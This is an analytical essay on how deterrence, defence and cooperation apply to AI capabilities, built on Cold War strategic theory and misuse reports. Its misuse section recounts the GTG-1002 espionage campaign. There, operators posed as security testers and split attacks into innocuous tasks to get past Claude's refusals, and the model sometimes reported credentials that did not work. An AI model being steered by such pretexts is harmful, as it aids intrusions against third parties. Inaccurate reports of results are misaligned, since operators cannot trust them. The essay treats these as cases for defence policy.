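# Deterrence, defence and cooperation as purposes of AI capabilities, and whether one can become another

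## The three purposes and why the question arises for AI

A state can hold military power to deter an attack, to defend against one, or to support agreements with a rival. Cold War strategists learned to distinguish these purposes because a weapon that served one of them well could be nearly useless for another. Governments and companies now hold AI systems with military uses, which again raises the question of what purposes a given system serves and whether being good for one makes it good for the others.

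Suppose the owner of an AI model that finds software flaws uses it to search the code that controls a power grid. The model picks out places where the code might break and writes inputs to test them, and staff keep the inputs that work. The search turns up a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the people who could repair it. If the grid belongs to a rival, the owner can keep the flaw secret and let the rival know that its power may go out if it attacks. If the owner runs the grid, its engineers can fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. The model could also help two rivals keep an agreement to limit what they run in their data centres. If they installed software to monitor those limits, either could search it for flaws that would let the other cheat.

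Whether this is three capabilities or one depends on how much counts as part of the capability, so the terms need careful definition. The search is the same each time, but almost everything after it is different. To threaten the rival, the owner needs people who can get into the rival's network and stay there unnoticed, and a government whose threats the rival believes. To protect the home grid, the owner needs engineers who can repair the code without stopping the electricity. To check on a partner, the owner needs access to the partner's software, which the partner has to grant.

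### The terms

A capability is what an actor can do with its people, equipment, software and models, regardless of what it intends. A submarine with a trained crew is a capability. A flaw-finding model is part of a capability that also includes the computers and staff that run it.

A purpose, or role, is the effect on another actor for which someone holds or uses a capability. One capability can have several purposes. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling gives the example of a jail, which succeeds at keeping criminals off the streets when it holds many of them, but succeeds at frightening people out of crime when few have to go in. Similarly, when a company monitors how people use its AI model, a long list of blocked accounts is a good sign if the company wanted to interrupt misuse, but a bad sign if it hoped to discourage it.

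The atomic bomb could serve either aggression or deterrence from the start. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker had no retaliation to fear, and that the bomb discourages aggression against a country that can strike back.

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect to lose by doing it. Osinga and Sweijs (2021), in *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, include a chapter by the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr that separates deterrence from compellence, the attempt to force an actor to do something. Mazarr also divides deterrence in two:

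- Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return for the act. A nuclear power threatens to destroy the cities of a country that attacks it. With AI, a state might threaten to answer an attack on its grid by exploiting flaws that its models have found in the attacker's grid.
- Deterrence by denial rests on the expectation that the act will fail or gain too little. An army stations troops where an invader would have to pass. An AI developer builds safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can do with a model), and someone who wants help with a poison expects to get none and does not try.

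Defence means reducing the harm or loss that an attack causes once it happens. Anti-aircraft guns do this, and so does an AI system that detects an intruder in a hospital's network and disconnects the infected machines. Defence and deterrence by denial use the same equipment, and Mazarr even equates a capability to deny with a capability to defend. But a defence that nobody knows about reduces damage without deterring anyone, and a bluff may deter attackers even though it could not stop an attack.

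Détente is the managed easing of tension between parties that remain rivals. NATO's Harmel Report of 1967 named it as a task of the alliance alongside military strength, and the United States and the Soviet Union practised it in the early 1970s. An AI version might be two governments that compete to build the strongest models but still warn each other of accidents.

A cooperative arrangement is more specific. It is a formal or tacit agreement by which rivals limit, disclose or coordinate what they do. One example is the treaty under which Washington and Moscow gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Yamashita recounts in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that the United States ended the treaty in 2019. The data-centre limit in the opening example would be a cooperative arrangement for AI. Capabilities support détente mostly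 through such arrangements, above all through verification, which means checking that the parties keep their agreement.

Schelling distinguishes defence, a contest of strength in which the enemy's wishes do not matter, from deterrence, which is a kind of bargaining. The opponent has to understand what the threatener wants and believe that the harm will not come if it complies, because a country that expects destruction either way has no reason to hold back. The two sides therefore need some common interest, if only in avoiding damage to both. On this view deterrence already involves a little cooperation, which matters for whether one can become the other.

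### How nuclear weapons separated deterrence from defence

Before 1945, few people had to choose between deterring and defending. According to *Deterrence, Defense, and Disengagement* (Snyder, 1962), deterrence in that period more or less followed from being good at defence. Invaders hesitated to attack an army that could repel them.

Threats of punishment did exist, and some were very cruel. Schelling quotes the message that the Persians prepared for the Ionian cities, which threatened them with slavery if they fought and lost. But the Persians had to win the battle before they could carry out the threat, so an army that could stop them at the walls would also have removed it.

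The atomic bomb removed that condition. Brodie explained the change through air defence. Bombing in the Second World War did its damage over months and years, which gave fighters and guns time to wear the attacker down. They rarely stopped every aircraft, and even an inferior air force could usually get some planes through if it accepted heavy losses. A city could survive those few planes when they carried ordinary explosives, but not when they carried atomic bombs. A defence that would have been considered excellent in 1944 was therefore no longer adequate.

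That left the ability to hit back. Brodie argued that retaliation need not be certain to deter, since an aggressor who sees a good chance of losing its own cities will find no victory worth the loss. He concluded that the American military establishment had so far existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

Retaliation protects nobody once deterrence has failed. The United States threatened the Soviet Union with about a hundred million deaths, and Schelling points out that those deaths would not have helped stop a Soviet attack, particularly one that was already over. A nuclear missile could thus deter an attack that it could not stop. Conversely, a country may be able to resist an invasion but have no means of devastating the invader's homeland, as Torsvoll (2017) notes in a review of Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense*.

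This affected what governments bought and promised. Snyder was reviewing a book by the British military analyst B. H. Liddell Hart, who thought that nuclear bombers might well deter an all-out attack on Western Europe but had no value for defending it, because using them meant mutual suicide. NATO therefore needed other forces for smaller attacks. In Yamashita's account, American strategists were also split between a "deterrence school", which cared most about keeping the mutual threat stable, and a "defence school", which cared about what to do if the threat failed. Relying on the mutual threat could calm relations with the Soviet Union but leave the European allies doubting that the United States would risk its own cities for them. Preparing to fight a nuclear war could reassure the allies but also tempt one side to strike early.

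### Whom a threat can reach

Cold War deterrence was aimed at an opponent who was unusually easy to identify. Brodie found it almost absurd to suppose that the victim of an atomic attack would not know who had made it. There were only two or three great powers, and an attack would follow a long and visible quarrel. With AI, the opponent is harder to identify. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, worry about states, small groups with few resources, and AI systems outside human control. The companies that develop the models should be added to that list.

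A rough formula helps to show why these actors differ. Yamashita takes it from the political scientist Alexander George and cautions that it is only a model. Deterrence is likely to work when the aggressor believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C is the aggressor's cost, R is the damage it expects to suffer, and B is what it hopes to gain. Suppose the gain is worth 10 and the cost and damage together come to 100. Then any probability of retaliation above one in eleven, about 9%, is enough. This is Brodie's point in numbers: a large threat does not have to be certain. But if the attacker thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone will trace the attack and respond, the left side is 5, the right side is 9.5, and the threat fails. To restore it the defender would have to threaten harm of more than 190.

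States fit the formula best because they have territory, industry and leaders who want to stay in office, and they can receive a warning. The weak point is p. Generous and colleagues expect AI to make some attacks very hard to trace, including sophisticated cyberattacks and biological weapons that take effect long after release, and say AI-made disinformation could hide the culprit. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in the volume edited by Osinga and Sweijs, notes that punishing any covert attack requires a guilty party, whereas protection and resilience work even when nobody has identified the attacker.

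Developers are easier to find than almost anyone else discussed here. A company that sells access to a model has offices, bank accounts and named directors, so courts and regulators can threaten it with fines or the loss of its business. This threat affects how carefully the company tests and guards its models. It has much less effect once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are public, because the company can no longer take them back.

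Schelling observes that societies deal with criminals mostly by punishing them afterwards, or threatening to, rather than by surrounding themselves with walls and armed guards. This works as long as the police catch enough offenders and the offenders have something to lose. Most of C and R does not apply to terrorists who expect to die. AI could make this group larger. Generous and colleagues argue that it lowers the talent, money and time that a dangerous weapon requires, and they admit that they have found no satisfactory answer. The measures they discuss, none of which threatens punishment, are rapid medical and chemical countermeasures, safeguards on models, and stronger efforts to keep dangerous technology from spreading.

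The last actor is an AI agent acting without authorization. An AI agent is software that carries out a series of actions towards a goal. In Schelling's example, a driver who forces his way into a junction threatens a collision, and the threat depends on the other driver valuing his car and his limbs. The threat would not work against an unmanned vehicle. Generous and colleagues similarly argue that deterrence needs an adversary that perceives a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour, and that a powerful AI outside human control may not do so.

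They argue this but report no experiment that tests it. An agent that plans ahead might well change its plan to avoid a shutdown. The harder problem is finding something to threaten if the agent can copy itself and obtain its own computing power. While a company still runs the agent, others can threaten the company. Brodie similarly suggested that a threat that fails to sway reckless rulers may still sway the officers around them.

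### The two questions

AI capabilities change quickly. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues saw no sign that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of a society. They also knew of no AI breakthrough that undermined American military superiority, though they warned that another state would keep such a breakthrough secret. Their assessment predates the cyber-capable models of 2026, so it is better read as a minimum estimate of current capabilities.

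Their argument about speed has held up better. They calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein shapes should have reached AlphaFold's accuracy in the 2070s. Meanwhile, construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of the next American nuclear force, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If threats change faster than a state can build a new force for each purpose, it will want to know whether its existing capabilities can serve another purpose. This hope dates back at least to the 1980s, when the Strategic Defense Initiative set out to replace the threat of nuclear retaliation with a shield against missiles.

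The first question is whether deterring misuse, defending against attack and supporting agreements are distinct purposes for AI capabilities, as they were for nuclear forces. The second is whether an actor that acquires a capability for one purpose can convert it to another, and what it would have to add or give up to do so.

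## How deterrence differs from defence

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder argued that a government should weigh deterrence and defence separately, and that the usual practice of counting deterrence among the jobs of a country's defences confuses them. Deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability to cause damage or take territory. Yamashita quotes Snyder's definition of the deterrent value of military forces as "their effect in reducing the likelihood of enemy military moves."

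As Torsvoll explains Snyder's terms, deterrence also comes before an attack, while defence begins once deterrence has failed. Snyder therefore wanted governments to assess separately which attacks each force discourages and how much harm it prevents if an attack comes anyway.

In *Deterrent or Defense* (1960), Liddell Hart in effect rated NATO's nuclear bombers high for deterrence and zero for defence. According to Snyder's summary, he thought it would be "lunacy" for the United States to start a thermonuclear war over a Soviet attack in Europe, but that Soviet leaders probably still feared that lunacy enough to attempt nothing more than limited attacks. These views are compatible because the bombers' deterrent value depended on what Soviet leaders feared, while their defensive value depended on what would happen if NATO used them. Snyder thought the book's most valuable contribution was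 on defending against those limited attacks, although he found some of its articles inconsistent with each other.

The RAND strategist Herman Kahn argued that even with the best possible deterrent, a country would still need to be able to fight and survive a war.

### Strength and the power to hurt

Schelling treats the contrast between defence and deterrence as part of a broader one between brute force and coercion. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2015) reproduces, he adds that brute force succeeds when it is used, whereas the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. For example, a nuclear missile that has stayed in its silo for thirty years may have done its job perfectly.

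Schelling also points out that opposing military strengths can cancel each other, but that one side's capacity to hurt does not cancel the other's. When ten divisions face ten equally good divisions, neither army may be able to advance. But if each side can destroy ten of the other's cities, the cities on both sides remain vulnerable, although the prospect of losing them may make each side less willing to strike. A country can therefore deter a much stronger opponent without matching its army.

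*Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) reports that "coercion" sounds like blackmail to soldiers and "brute force" sounds like indiscriminate violence. But brute force in Schelling's sense need not be brutal. Troops who hold a bridge with great restraint are using it, because they keep the enemy off the bridge whether or not the enemy is afraid.

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Art sorted the uses of military power into defence, deterrence, compellence and swaggering. Swaggering is partly a leftover category for displays of force that serve none of the other three purposes, such as a missile parade held for prestige.

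*The Use of Force in the International System and its Contemporary Examples* (2023) applies Art's list to current cases and finds compellence in Russia's war against Ukraine and swaggering in North Korea's behaviour. Art ties deterrence to punishment, so an army that discourages an invasion by being able to defeat it has no obvious place under deterrence in his list. Schelling's contrast has a similar gap. Snyder avoids it by counting anything that makes an attack less likely as deterrence, including the expectation of losing.

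### An attacker's calculation

A small invented example shows how the two effects come apart. Suppose an attacker attacks whenever

pG − (1 − p)L − qC > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what the attacker gains if it does, L is what the attacker loses if it fails, q is the chance of retaliation, and C is the harm that retaliation does to the attacker. In Alexander George's formula in the previous section, p stood for the chance of retaliation, and an attacker who suffered retaliation gained nothing. This formula allows an attacker to win and still be punished, as when an army takes a province and then loses a city at home.

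Suppose the attacker gains 100 if it succeeds, loses 20 if it fails, and loses 100 if the defender retaliates. It starts with an 80% chance of success and a 50% chance of suffering retaliation. Its expected net gain is 80 − 4 − 50 = 26, so it attacks. The defender can change the attacker's decision by improving its army until the attack has only a 40% chance of success, or by making its threat more credible until the chance of retaliation is 80%. Suppose also that the defender loses 100 if an attack succeeds.

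| Defender's choice | Chance of success (p) | Chance of retaliation (q) | Attacker's expected result | Defender's expected loss if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8 | 0.5 | 26 | 80 |
| Better denial | 0.4 | 0.5 | −22 | 40 |
| More credible threat | 0.8 | 0.8 | −4 | 80 |

Either improvement deters this attacker, but the attacker might want the prize more than the defender realised. If the prize is worth 200 to it, it expects to gain 18 against the better army and 76 against the more credible threat, so it attacks in both cases. The better army then halves the defender's expected loss, from 80 to 40. The more credible threat leaves the expected loss at 80, because retaliation hurts the attacker without giving the defender anything back.

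The defender may still do better to buy the threat than the army. Snyder's criterion, as Torsvoll reports it, is to minimise the sum of the cost of the forces and the expected loss from an attack, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose the two improvements cost the same, and the defender thinks an attack has a 10% chance of happening if it relies on the better army. The expected loss is then 10% of 40, or 4. If the threat reduces the chance of an attack to 2%, the expected loss is 2% of 80, or 1.6, and the threat is the better purchase. With these losses, the threat is better whenever it makes an attack less than half as likely as the army does.

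Snyder also put this in terms of marginal utility, the extra benefit from the next unit of spending. Since returns diminish, a government should keep moving money to whichever force would most reduce either the chance of an attack or the losses from one. This approach is sensible, but its probabilities are guesses about what another government will do.

The example also treats the chance of success and the chance of retaliation as independent, but with real forces the two are connected. Yamashita compares the two kinds of deterrence by how likely the response is and how much harm it would do. Troops who are attacked will probably fight back, but the harm they do to the attacker is limited and fairly easy to estimate. Nuclear retaliation would do enormous harm, but a government may hesitate to order it because the enemy can retaliate in turn.

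That hesitation led to what strategists call the stability-instability paradox. Once neither superpower could win an all-out nuclear war, each might feel freer to try something smaller, because the other would be unlikely to bring about its own destruction over a small loss. A force that deters one act well can therefore do very little to deter another.

Snyder thought that denial forces could make a threat of punishment either more or less credible. American troops on a border could act as a tripwire. Even if they were too few to stop an invasion, an attack that killed them would make an American response more likely. A large army there might make the threat less credible, if the enemy took it as a sign that Washington did not intend to use its nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) emphasises how defence can strengthen deterrence. It cites Kahn and the French thinker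 Raymond Aron on how attack and defence together make a more formidable deterrent, and traces the idea back to Sun Tzu's advice to take up an unbeatable position before trying to beat the enemy.

### A submarine, a secret and a fortress

A submarine armed with nuclear missiles is close to a pure deterrent. It hides at sea so that it can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, which makes it a second-strike force. It makes retaliation more likely and more damaging, but it does not change the attacker's chance of success, because it cannot hold a border or shoot down an incoming missile.

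The submarine does provide a little defence, because its crew could reduce further damage by firing at missiles that the attacker had not yet launched. Attacks on an opponent's weapons, rather than its cities or economy, are called counterforce. The Japanese analyst Shinichi Ogawa, whom Yamashita quotes, considered them the most effective way to limit damage in a nuclear war. The submarine's value for defence therefore depends on its targets, the accuracy of its missiles and how many weapons the attacker has left to hit.

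Missiles that survive an attack give a country the means to retaliate, but deterrence also requires the enemy to believe that the country will use them. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) questioned whether having many well-protected missiles, aiming them at cities and guaranteeing, say, ten million Russian dead would be enough to make deterrence stable.

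A secret defence is the opposite case. Suppose the defender in the example has secretly reduced the attacker's chance of success from 80% to 40%. The attacker still believes the chance is 80%, expects to gain 26, and attacks. The defence has halved the defender's expected loss without deterring anyone. A defender may accept the lack of deterrence if publicity would help the attacker find a way round the defence. The defence may also start to deter once it has been used, because the attacker then knows that something stopped the attack.

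A bluff can deter an attack without providing any defence. If the defender puts up dummy guns and the attacker believes they are real, the attacker expects a payoff of −22 and does not attack. If it attacks anyway, it still has an 80% chance of success.

Some defences are hard for attackers to assess even though nobody has hidden them. Richard Marsh's review of *Deterrence by Denial* in Strategic Studies Quarterly summarises an argument by the cyberwar specialist Martin Libicki that an attacker can learn whether a network is impenetrable only by trying to penetrate it. Attackers also commit most of their resources early, while preparing. Their later decision to strike depends on how good they think their preparations are, and the quality of the defences has little influence. Libicki concludes that deterrence by denial has dim prospects in cyberspace. If he is right, an AI system that repaired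 a network's flaws every night could protect it very well but deter very few attackers.

A visible fortification serves both defence and deterrence, because it makes an attack less likely to succeed and lets the attacker see this beforehand. It can still succeed at one and fail at the other. *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023) describes how India stationed troops in difficult mountain terrain along its frontier with China, ready to fight a battle of attrition. China attacked anyway in the border clashes of September 1967, so the troops had not deterred it. But the Chinese army made no inroads into Indian territory and withdrew. Snyder's two scores for these troops would be low for deterrence and high for defence.

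### Does deterrence by denial collapse the distinction?

Like Mazarr, Defense Priorities (2025) equates denial with defence. It describes denial as showing the ability and will to defeat an adversary, "in other words, to stage a successful defense." One could object that if the deterrent effect comes entirely from how well the forces would fight, there is no point in treating deterrence and defence as two purposes.

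Snyder admitted, in a passage Yamashita quotes, that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between denial and punishment. An army that blocks an invasion also kills invaders, which is a loss to their government. In the example, better denial would probably lower p and also raise L, the loss from failure.

But the objection shows only that one force can have both effects, which Snyder accepted. The secret defence, the bluff and the Indian troops each had one effect without the other. The two effects also need different evidence. An analyst can judge a defence by counting the attacks it stopped, but has to judge a deterrent by finding attacks that somebody considered and then abandoned because of it.

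That is much harder, and researchers often fail to do it. Marsh criticises two chapters of *Deterrence by Denial* for this. Dima Adamsky's chapter describes how Israel came to rely more on static defences when its punitive operations lost their deterrent effect. It covers advances in missile and civil defence but does not link them to any enemy decision to call off an attack. Marsh finds the same gap in Jonathan Trexel's chapter on Japanese missile defence against North Korea. These defences may well have deterred someone, but evidence that they work as defences does not show that they did.

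Scholars have proposed several ways to clarify the concepts. In the same book, James Wirtz makes deterrence a subset of defence and writes of "defense by deterrence." Marsh objects that this mixes up the things the editors hoped to distinguish. John Sawyer, who studies counterterrorism, excludes denial from deterrence. A threat of punishment is a promise to respond if the attacker acts, while a locked door changes the attacker's prospects now, whatever the owner would do later. Sawyer therefore calls the door's effect "dissuasion by denial."

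This is a good point about denial, since the owner of a locked door does not have to convince a burglar that he has the nerve to lock it. But Snyder's distinction still holds after Sawyer's renaming, because dissuading a burglar from trying and keeping him out are different effects.

Zilincik and Sweijs go further and treat denial as a strategy in its own right, which they define as frustrating an adversary's military power. They divide it into four forms by place and time:

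- Capability elimination destroys or withholds the means of attack before the adversary can use them. Allied commandos did this when they sabotaged heavy-water plants to hinder the Nazi nuclear programme.
- Operational paralysis stops an attack on its way to the target.
- Tactical degradation makes the attacking force less effective during the battle.
- Strategic effect reduction limits what the attack achieves at home after it has done its damage.

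The commando raid does not fit the simple rule that deterrence comes before an attack and defence after it. The raid came before any nuclear attack, but it worked by reducing what the German programme could do, not by changing anyone's mind. Snyder's distinction between intentions and capability fits the raid better than one based on timing.

Zilincik and Sweijs also see practical advantages in denial. A government can demonstrate its forces in exercises more easily than it can prove that it would carry out a punishment, and those forces remain useful if deterrence fails. The first advantage is smaller where Libicki's argument applies, because a network's owner has few ways to demonstrate its defences without helping intruders. The second is less affected, because a defence can work even if the attacker never believed it would.

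The distinction between deterrence and defence makes the least difference to what a government buys when it pursues deterrence by denial, because better and more visible defences usually serve both purposes. The distinction matters more when a government must choose between defences and a threat of punishment.

### Dividing a budget between denial and punishment

Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, studies that choice with a model from game theory. A defender has a total military capacity Q, which it divides between denial D and punishment P. An aggressor with a fixed army A sees the division and decides whether to fight. If it does, the defender's chance of winning is

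Dᵐ / (Dᵐ + Aᵐ)

where m is greater than 1. This means that the stronger side wins more often than its share of the total strength would suggest, and that a very small army has almost no chance.

Punishment does not affect who wins. Each unit lowers the aggressor's payoff from war by c, so P units lower it by cP. The aggressor's expected payoff from war is its chance of winning times the value of victory, W, minus its chance of losing times the loss from defeat, L, minus cP. It fights if this exceeds its payoff from peace. The defender does not know exactly how much the aggressor values peace, so it cannot rule out war and tries to minimise the chance of it.

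The best division depends on how strong the defender is. In Nakao's numerical illustration, W and L are both 5, c is 2, m is 3 and the aggressor's army is 2. A defender with a capacity below 1.51 should buy only punishment. Between 1.51 and 2.86 it should buy only denial. Above 2.86 it should keep denial at 2.86 and spend the rest on punishment. Putting three capacities into his formulas gives these chances of peace:

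| Defender's capacity | All punishment | All denial | Best division for keeping the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% | All punishment: 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | All denial: 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 89% | 2.86 denial and 1.14 punishment: 97% |

The pattern arises because defensive force and punishment have different returns. The first few soldiers add almost nothing to a defence, because an army that small will lose anyway. In the middle range, each addition noticeably improves the defender's chance of winning. Once the defender is already likely to win, more soldiers help little, but another unit of punishment harms the aggressor as much as the last one did.

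The split between punishment and denial that best prevents war can be a poor one for fighting it. With a capacity of 4, the recommended split gives the defender a 75% chance of winning if war comes, compared with 89% if all the capacity went to denial. With a capacity of 1, the recommended split is all punishment, so the defender is certain to lose a war, whereas putting everything into denial would give it an 11% chance of winning.

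In an appendix, Nakao lets the defender care about the outcome of a war as well as about avoiding it. With his numbers, the defender should then switch from punishment to denial at a capacity of 0.98 instead of 1.51. At a capacity of 1.2, for example, a defender that only wants to prevent war should choose punishment, but one that also cares about the outcome should choose denial.

Nakao says a government that minds losing should start adding punishment at a capacity of 2.44, but he gets that figure by comparing an all-denial force with an all-punishment one. If the government can combine the two and his other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises to about 3.65. Caring about the outcome of a war therefore favours denial in both weak and strong countries.

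Nakao suggests that North Korea and terrorist organisations resemble the weak defender, that Germany, Italy and Japan resemble the middle one, and that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council resemble the strong one. These examples illustrate the model but do not test it. The model has only two players and leaves out alliances, and German or Japanese forces would be hard to explain without the American nuclear guarantee. He also cites empirical studies by Robert Pape and by Monica Duffy Toft and Yuri Zhukov, who found denial more effective than punishment.

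The model also assumes that every unit of force stays in the role the defender bought it for. Nakao acknowledges that this assumption fits some weapons better than others. Missile defence serves denial and an intercontinental missile serves punishment, but a multi-role fighter or a cruise missile can do either. A defender with many such weapons faces a milder trade-off between the two, although political scientists disagree about how fungible military force is.

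### Stopping an attacker and frightening others

The distinction has a moral side too. *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (Farrell, 1990) separates direct self-defence, which is violence aimed at stopping an attack under way, from deterrent violence, which is meant to intimidate people out of attacking. Most people find direct self-defence much easier to justify. Someone who harms an attacker as a warning to others seems to be using one person as a tool for controlling the rest, an objection Farrell traces to Kant.

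Farrell starts from the principle that if a wrongdoer knowingly forces a victim to choose between harming him and being harmed herself, she may harm him, provided the harm is roughly proportionate. This justifies self-defence, and Farrell argues that it also justifies some deterrence. If onlookers see an attacker go unpunished, they might attack the victim next. The original attacker has then exposed her to a new danger, and she may punish him to remove it.

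But this covers only as much punishment as it takes to restore the safety she had before. To justify more, Farrell considers threats that the victim made in advance. He rejects the idea that anyone who may make a threat may always carry it out. He imagines two people alone on an island, one of whom threatens to kill the other if attacked. The other attacks and fails, then has a change of heart and will certainly never attack again. The threat was justified because it might prevent an attack, but killing him now would protect nobody.

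The owner of a device that retaliated without further orders would have to justify only installing it, whereas someone who makes an ordinary threat may have to justify both making it and carrying it out. Farrell thinks that carrying out a threat can be justified when backing down would damage the victim's credibility and so expose her to further attacks. The islander does not have this reason, which concerns the future.

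The islander is like a government whose nuclear threat has failed to prevent an attack. If no further attack is coming and no one is left to deter, retaliation only kills more people. Missile defence avoids this problem because a government builds an interceptor and fires it for the same reason, to shoot down incoming missiles.

Farrell's principles also permit threats only against wrongdoers. He leaves open whether something else could justify threatening innocent people to influence an aggressor, as a threat to destroy a city does.

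## Deterring people and states from misusing AI

A threat meant to deter the misuse of AI has to reach people who may be using false names in unknown countries. For the threat to work, somebody must be able to detect the misuse, trace it to a person or organisation, and penalise them. Potential misusers must also expect this beforehand, because a penalty they do not foresee cannot deter them. Slides by the American research firm NSI (2024) on the abuse of generative AI list similar gaps: credible penalties, correct attribution and a way to reach the people responsible.

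AI helps most with detection. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can examine every request. It can train classifiers to score conversations for signs of misuse, and probes to look for such signs in the model's internal activity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many accounts it missed.

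To attribute an attack, analysts compare its traces, such as servers, malware and targets, with those of earlier attacks. Lynch and Morrison (2023), in *Deterrence Through AI-Enabled Detection and Attribution*, propose using AI to support this work. Identity checks can also help by tying an account to a real person or company before misuse occurs.

AI plays a much smaller role in punishing misuse. A developer can close an account, but only a court can send someone to prison and only a government can impose sanctions.

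Publicizing an AI capability lets potential misusers know what to expect. In Lawfare, the security researcher Joe Burton argues that nuclear deterrence worked because people knew what a nuclear explosion looked like, and that an AI capability nobody can demonstrate will deter little. But he also warns that, as with network defences, revealing how a capability works can help an adversary evade it.

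### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic calls the group behind the operation GTG-1002. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

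The operators chose the targets, and their software split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

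The sustained activity eventually led to the operation's detection, but by then the group had already launched its attacks. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It described the attack's phases in detail but published no server addresses, malware samples or other technical evidence that outsiders could use to check the attribution. It also shared information with the authorities, who may have seen more than it published.

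The reported consequences for the attackers were small. They lost their accounts, and Anthropic warned affected organisations and improved its classifiers. In describing the case, Anthropic named no individual and mentioned no indictment or sanctions. It also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Closing the Claude accounts would not have removed intruders from those networks, although warning the victims may have helped to do so.

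Nothing in the case shows that it deterred anyone else. Earlier publicity had apparently not deterred the group itself. A few weeks before the detection, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had described how the company responded to an extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud and a seller of AI-generated ransomware, though GTG-1002 may have started before that publication.

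Later events are more informative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This makes a strong deterrent effect unlikely, but a weak one is still possible, because AI models were improving over the same period and misuse might have grown even faster without the bans. The evidence is also limited, because Anthropic chose notable cases and can see only what happens on Claude.

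The penalties Anthropic reports in 2026 are also much the same. In one case, it traced an espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. It knew that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. Anthropic says it responded by banning the accounts and adding monitoring.

In a prosecution from the same year, a former Google engineer was convicted of economic espionage and the theft of AI technology (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Priorities*). He stole from an AI company rather than misusing its model, but he was a known employee whom an American court could try. The students in Hunan were also identifiable, but an American court would have had great difficulty bringing them to trial.

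### Refusing a request and deterring it

GTG-1002's operators expected Claude to refuse to attack anyone, so they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model that it was testing defences. The prospect of a refusal did not deter them from trying to use it.

A refusal prevents the model from helping with that request, but it deters only people who expect it and give up. Suppose 100 people consider asking a model for help with malware. The safeguards deter 60 of them, who expect a refusal and never ask. Of the 40 who ask, the model refuses 35 and helps five. The developer's logs show only those 40. If the other 60 went to another company's model, the safeguards deterred them from using this model but not from making malware.

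In two of Anthropic's 2026 cases, attempts at misuse were blocked but the people behind them were not deterred. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to claims from anonymous sources. In the other case, a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the criminal kept trying.

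One pattern in the same cases does look like deterrence by denial. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and Mythos has safeguards that greatly limit harmful cyber work. Attackers may have avoided these models because they expected refusals. But they may instead have lacked access to them, or misused them without Anthropic noticing.

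### Certainty and severity of punishment

Criminologists have studied for decades what makes a threat of punishment work. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin for policymakers and lawmakers. In *Deterrence*, Nagin argues that the certainty of apprehension deters people, rather than the severity of the consequences that follow. This refines the conventional view that certain punishment deters more than severe punishment.

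Tyler (2024) comes to a similar view in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a later review for a US defence research project. He ranks the perceived certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last, but stresses that the effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk has little or no effect on behaviour until people estimate it at around 30%.

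Under Alexander George's formula in the first section, a defender could make up for a low chance of retaliation by threatening more harm. A harsher threat will not help much if people largely ignore small risks.

The 30% threshold is also hard to reach, because the chances of detection, attribution and punishment multiply. If a developer detects 80% of misuse, investigators trace half of that to a named person, and the authorities can reach a quarter of those people, the overall risk of punishment is 10%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 12.5%, so better monitoring adds little to deterrence when the authorities can reach few of the people it catches. To reach 30%, each step would have to succeed about two-thirds of the time. The threshold comes from research on ordinary crime and may be different for AI misuse, but the chances multiply either way.

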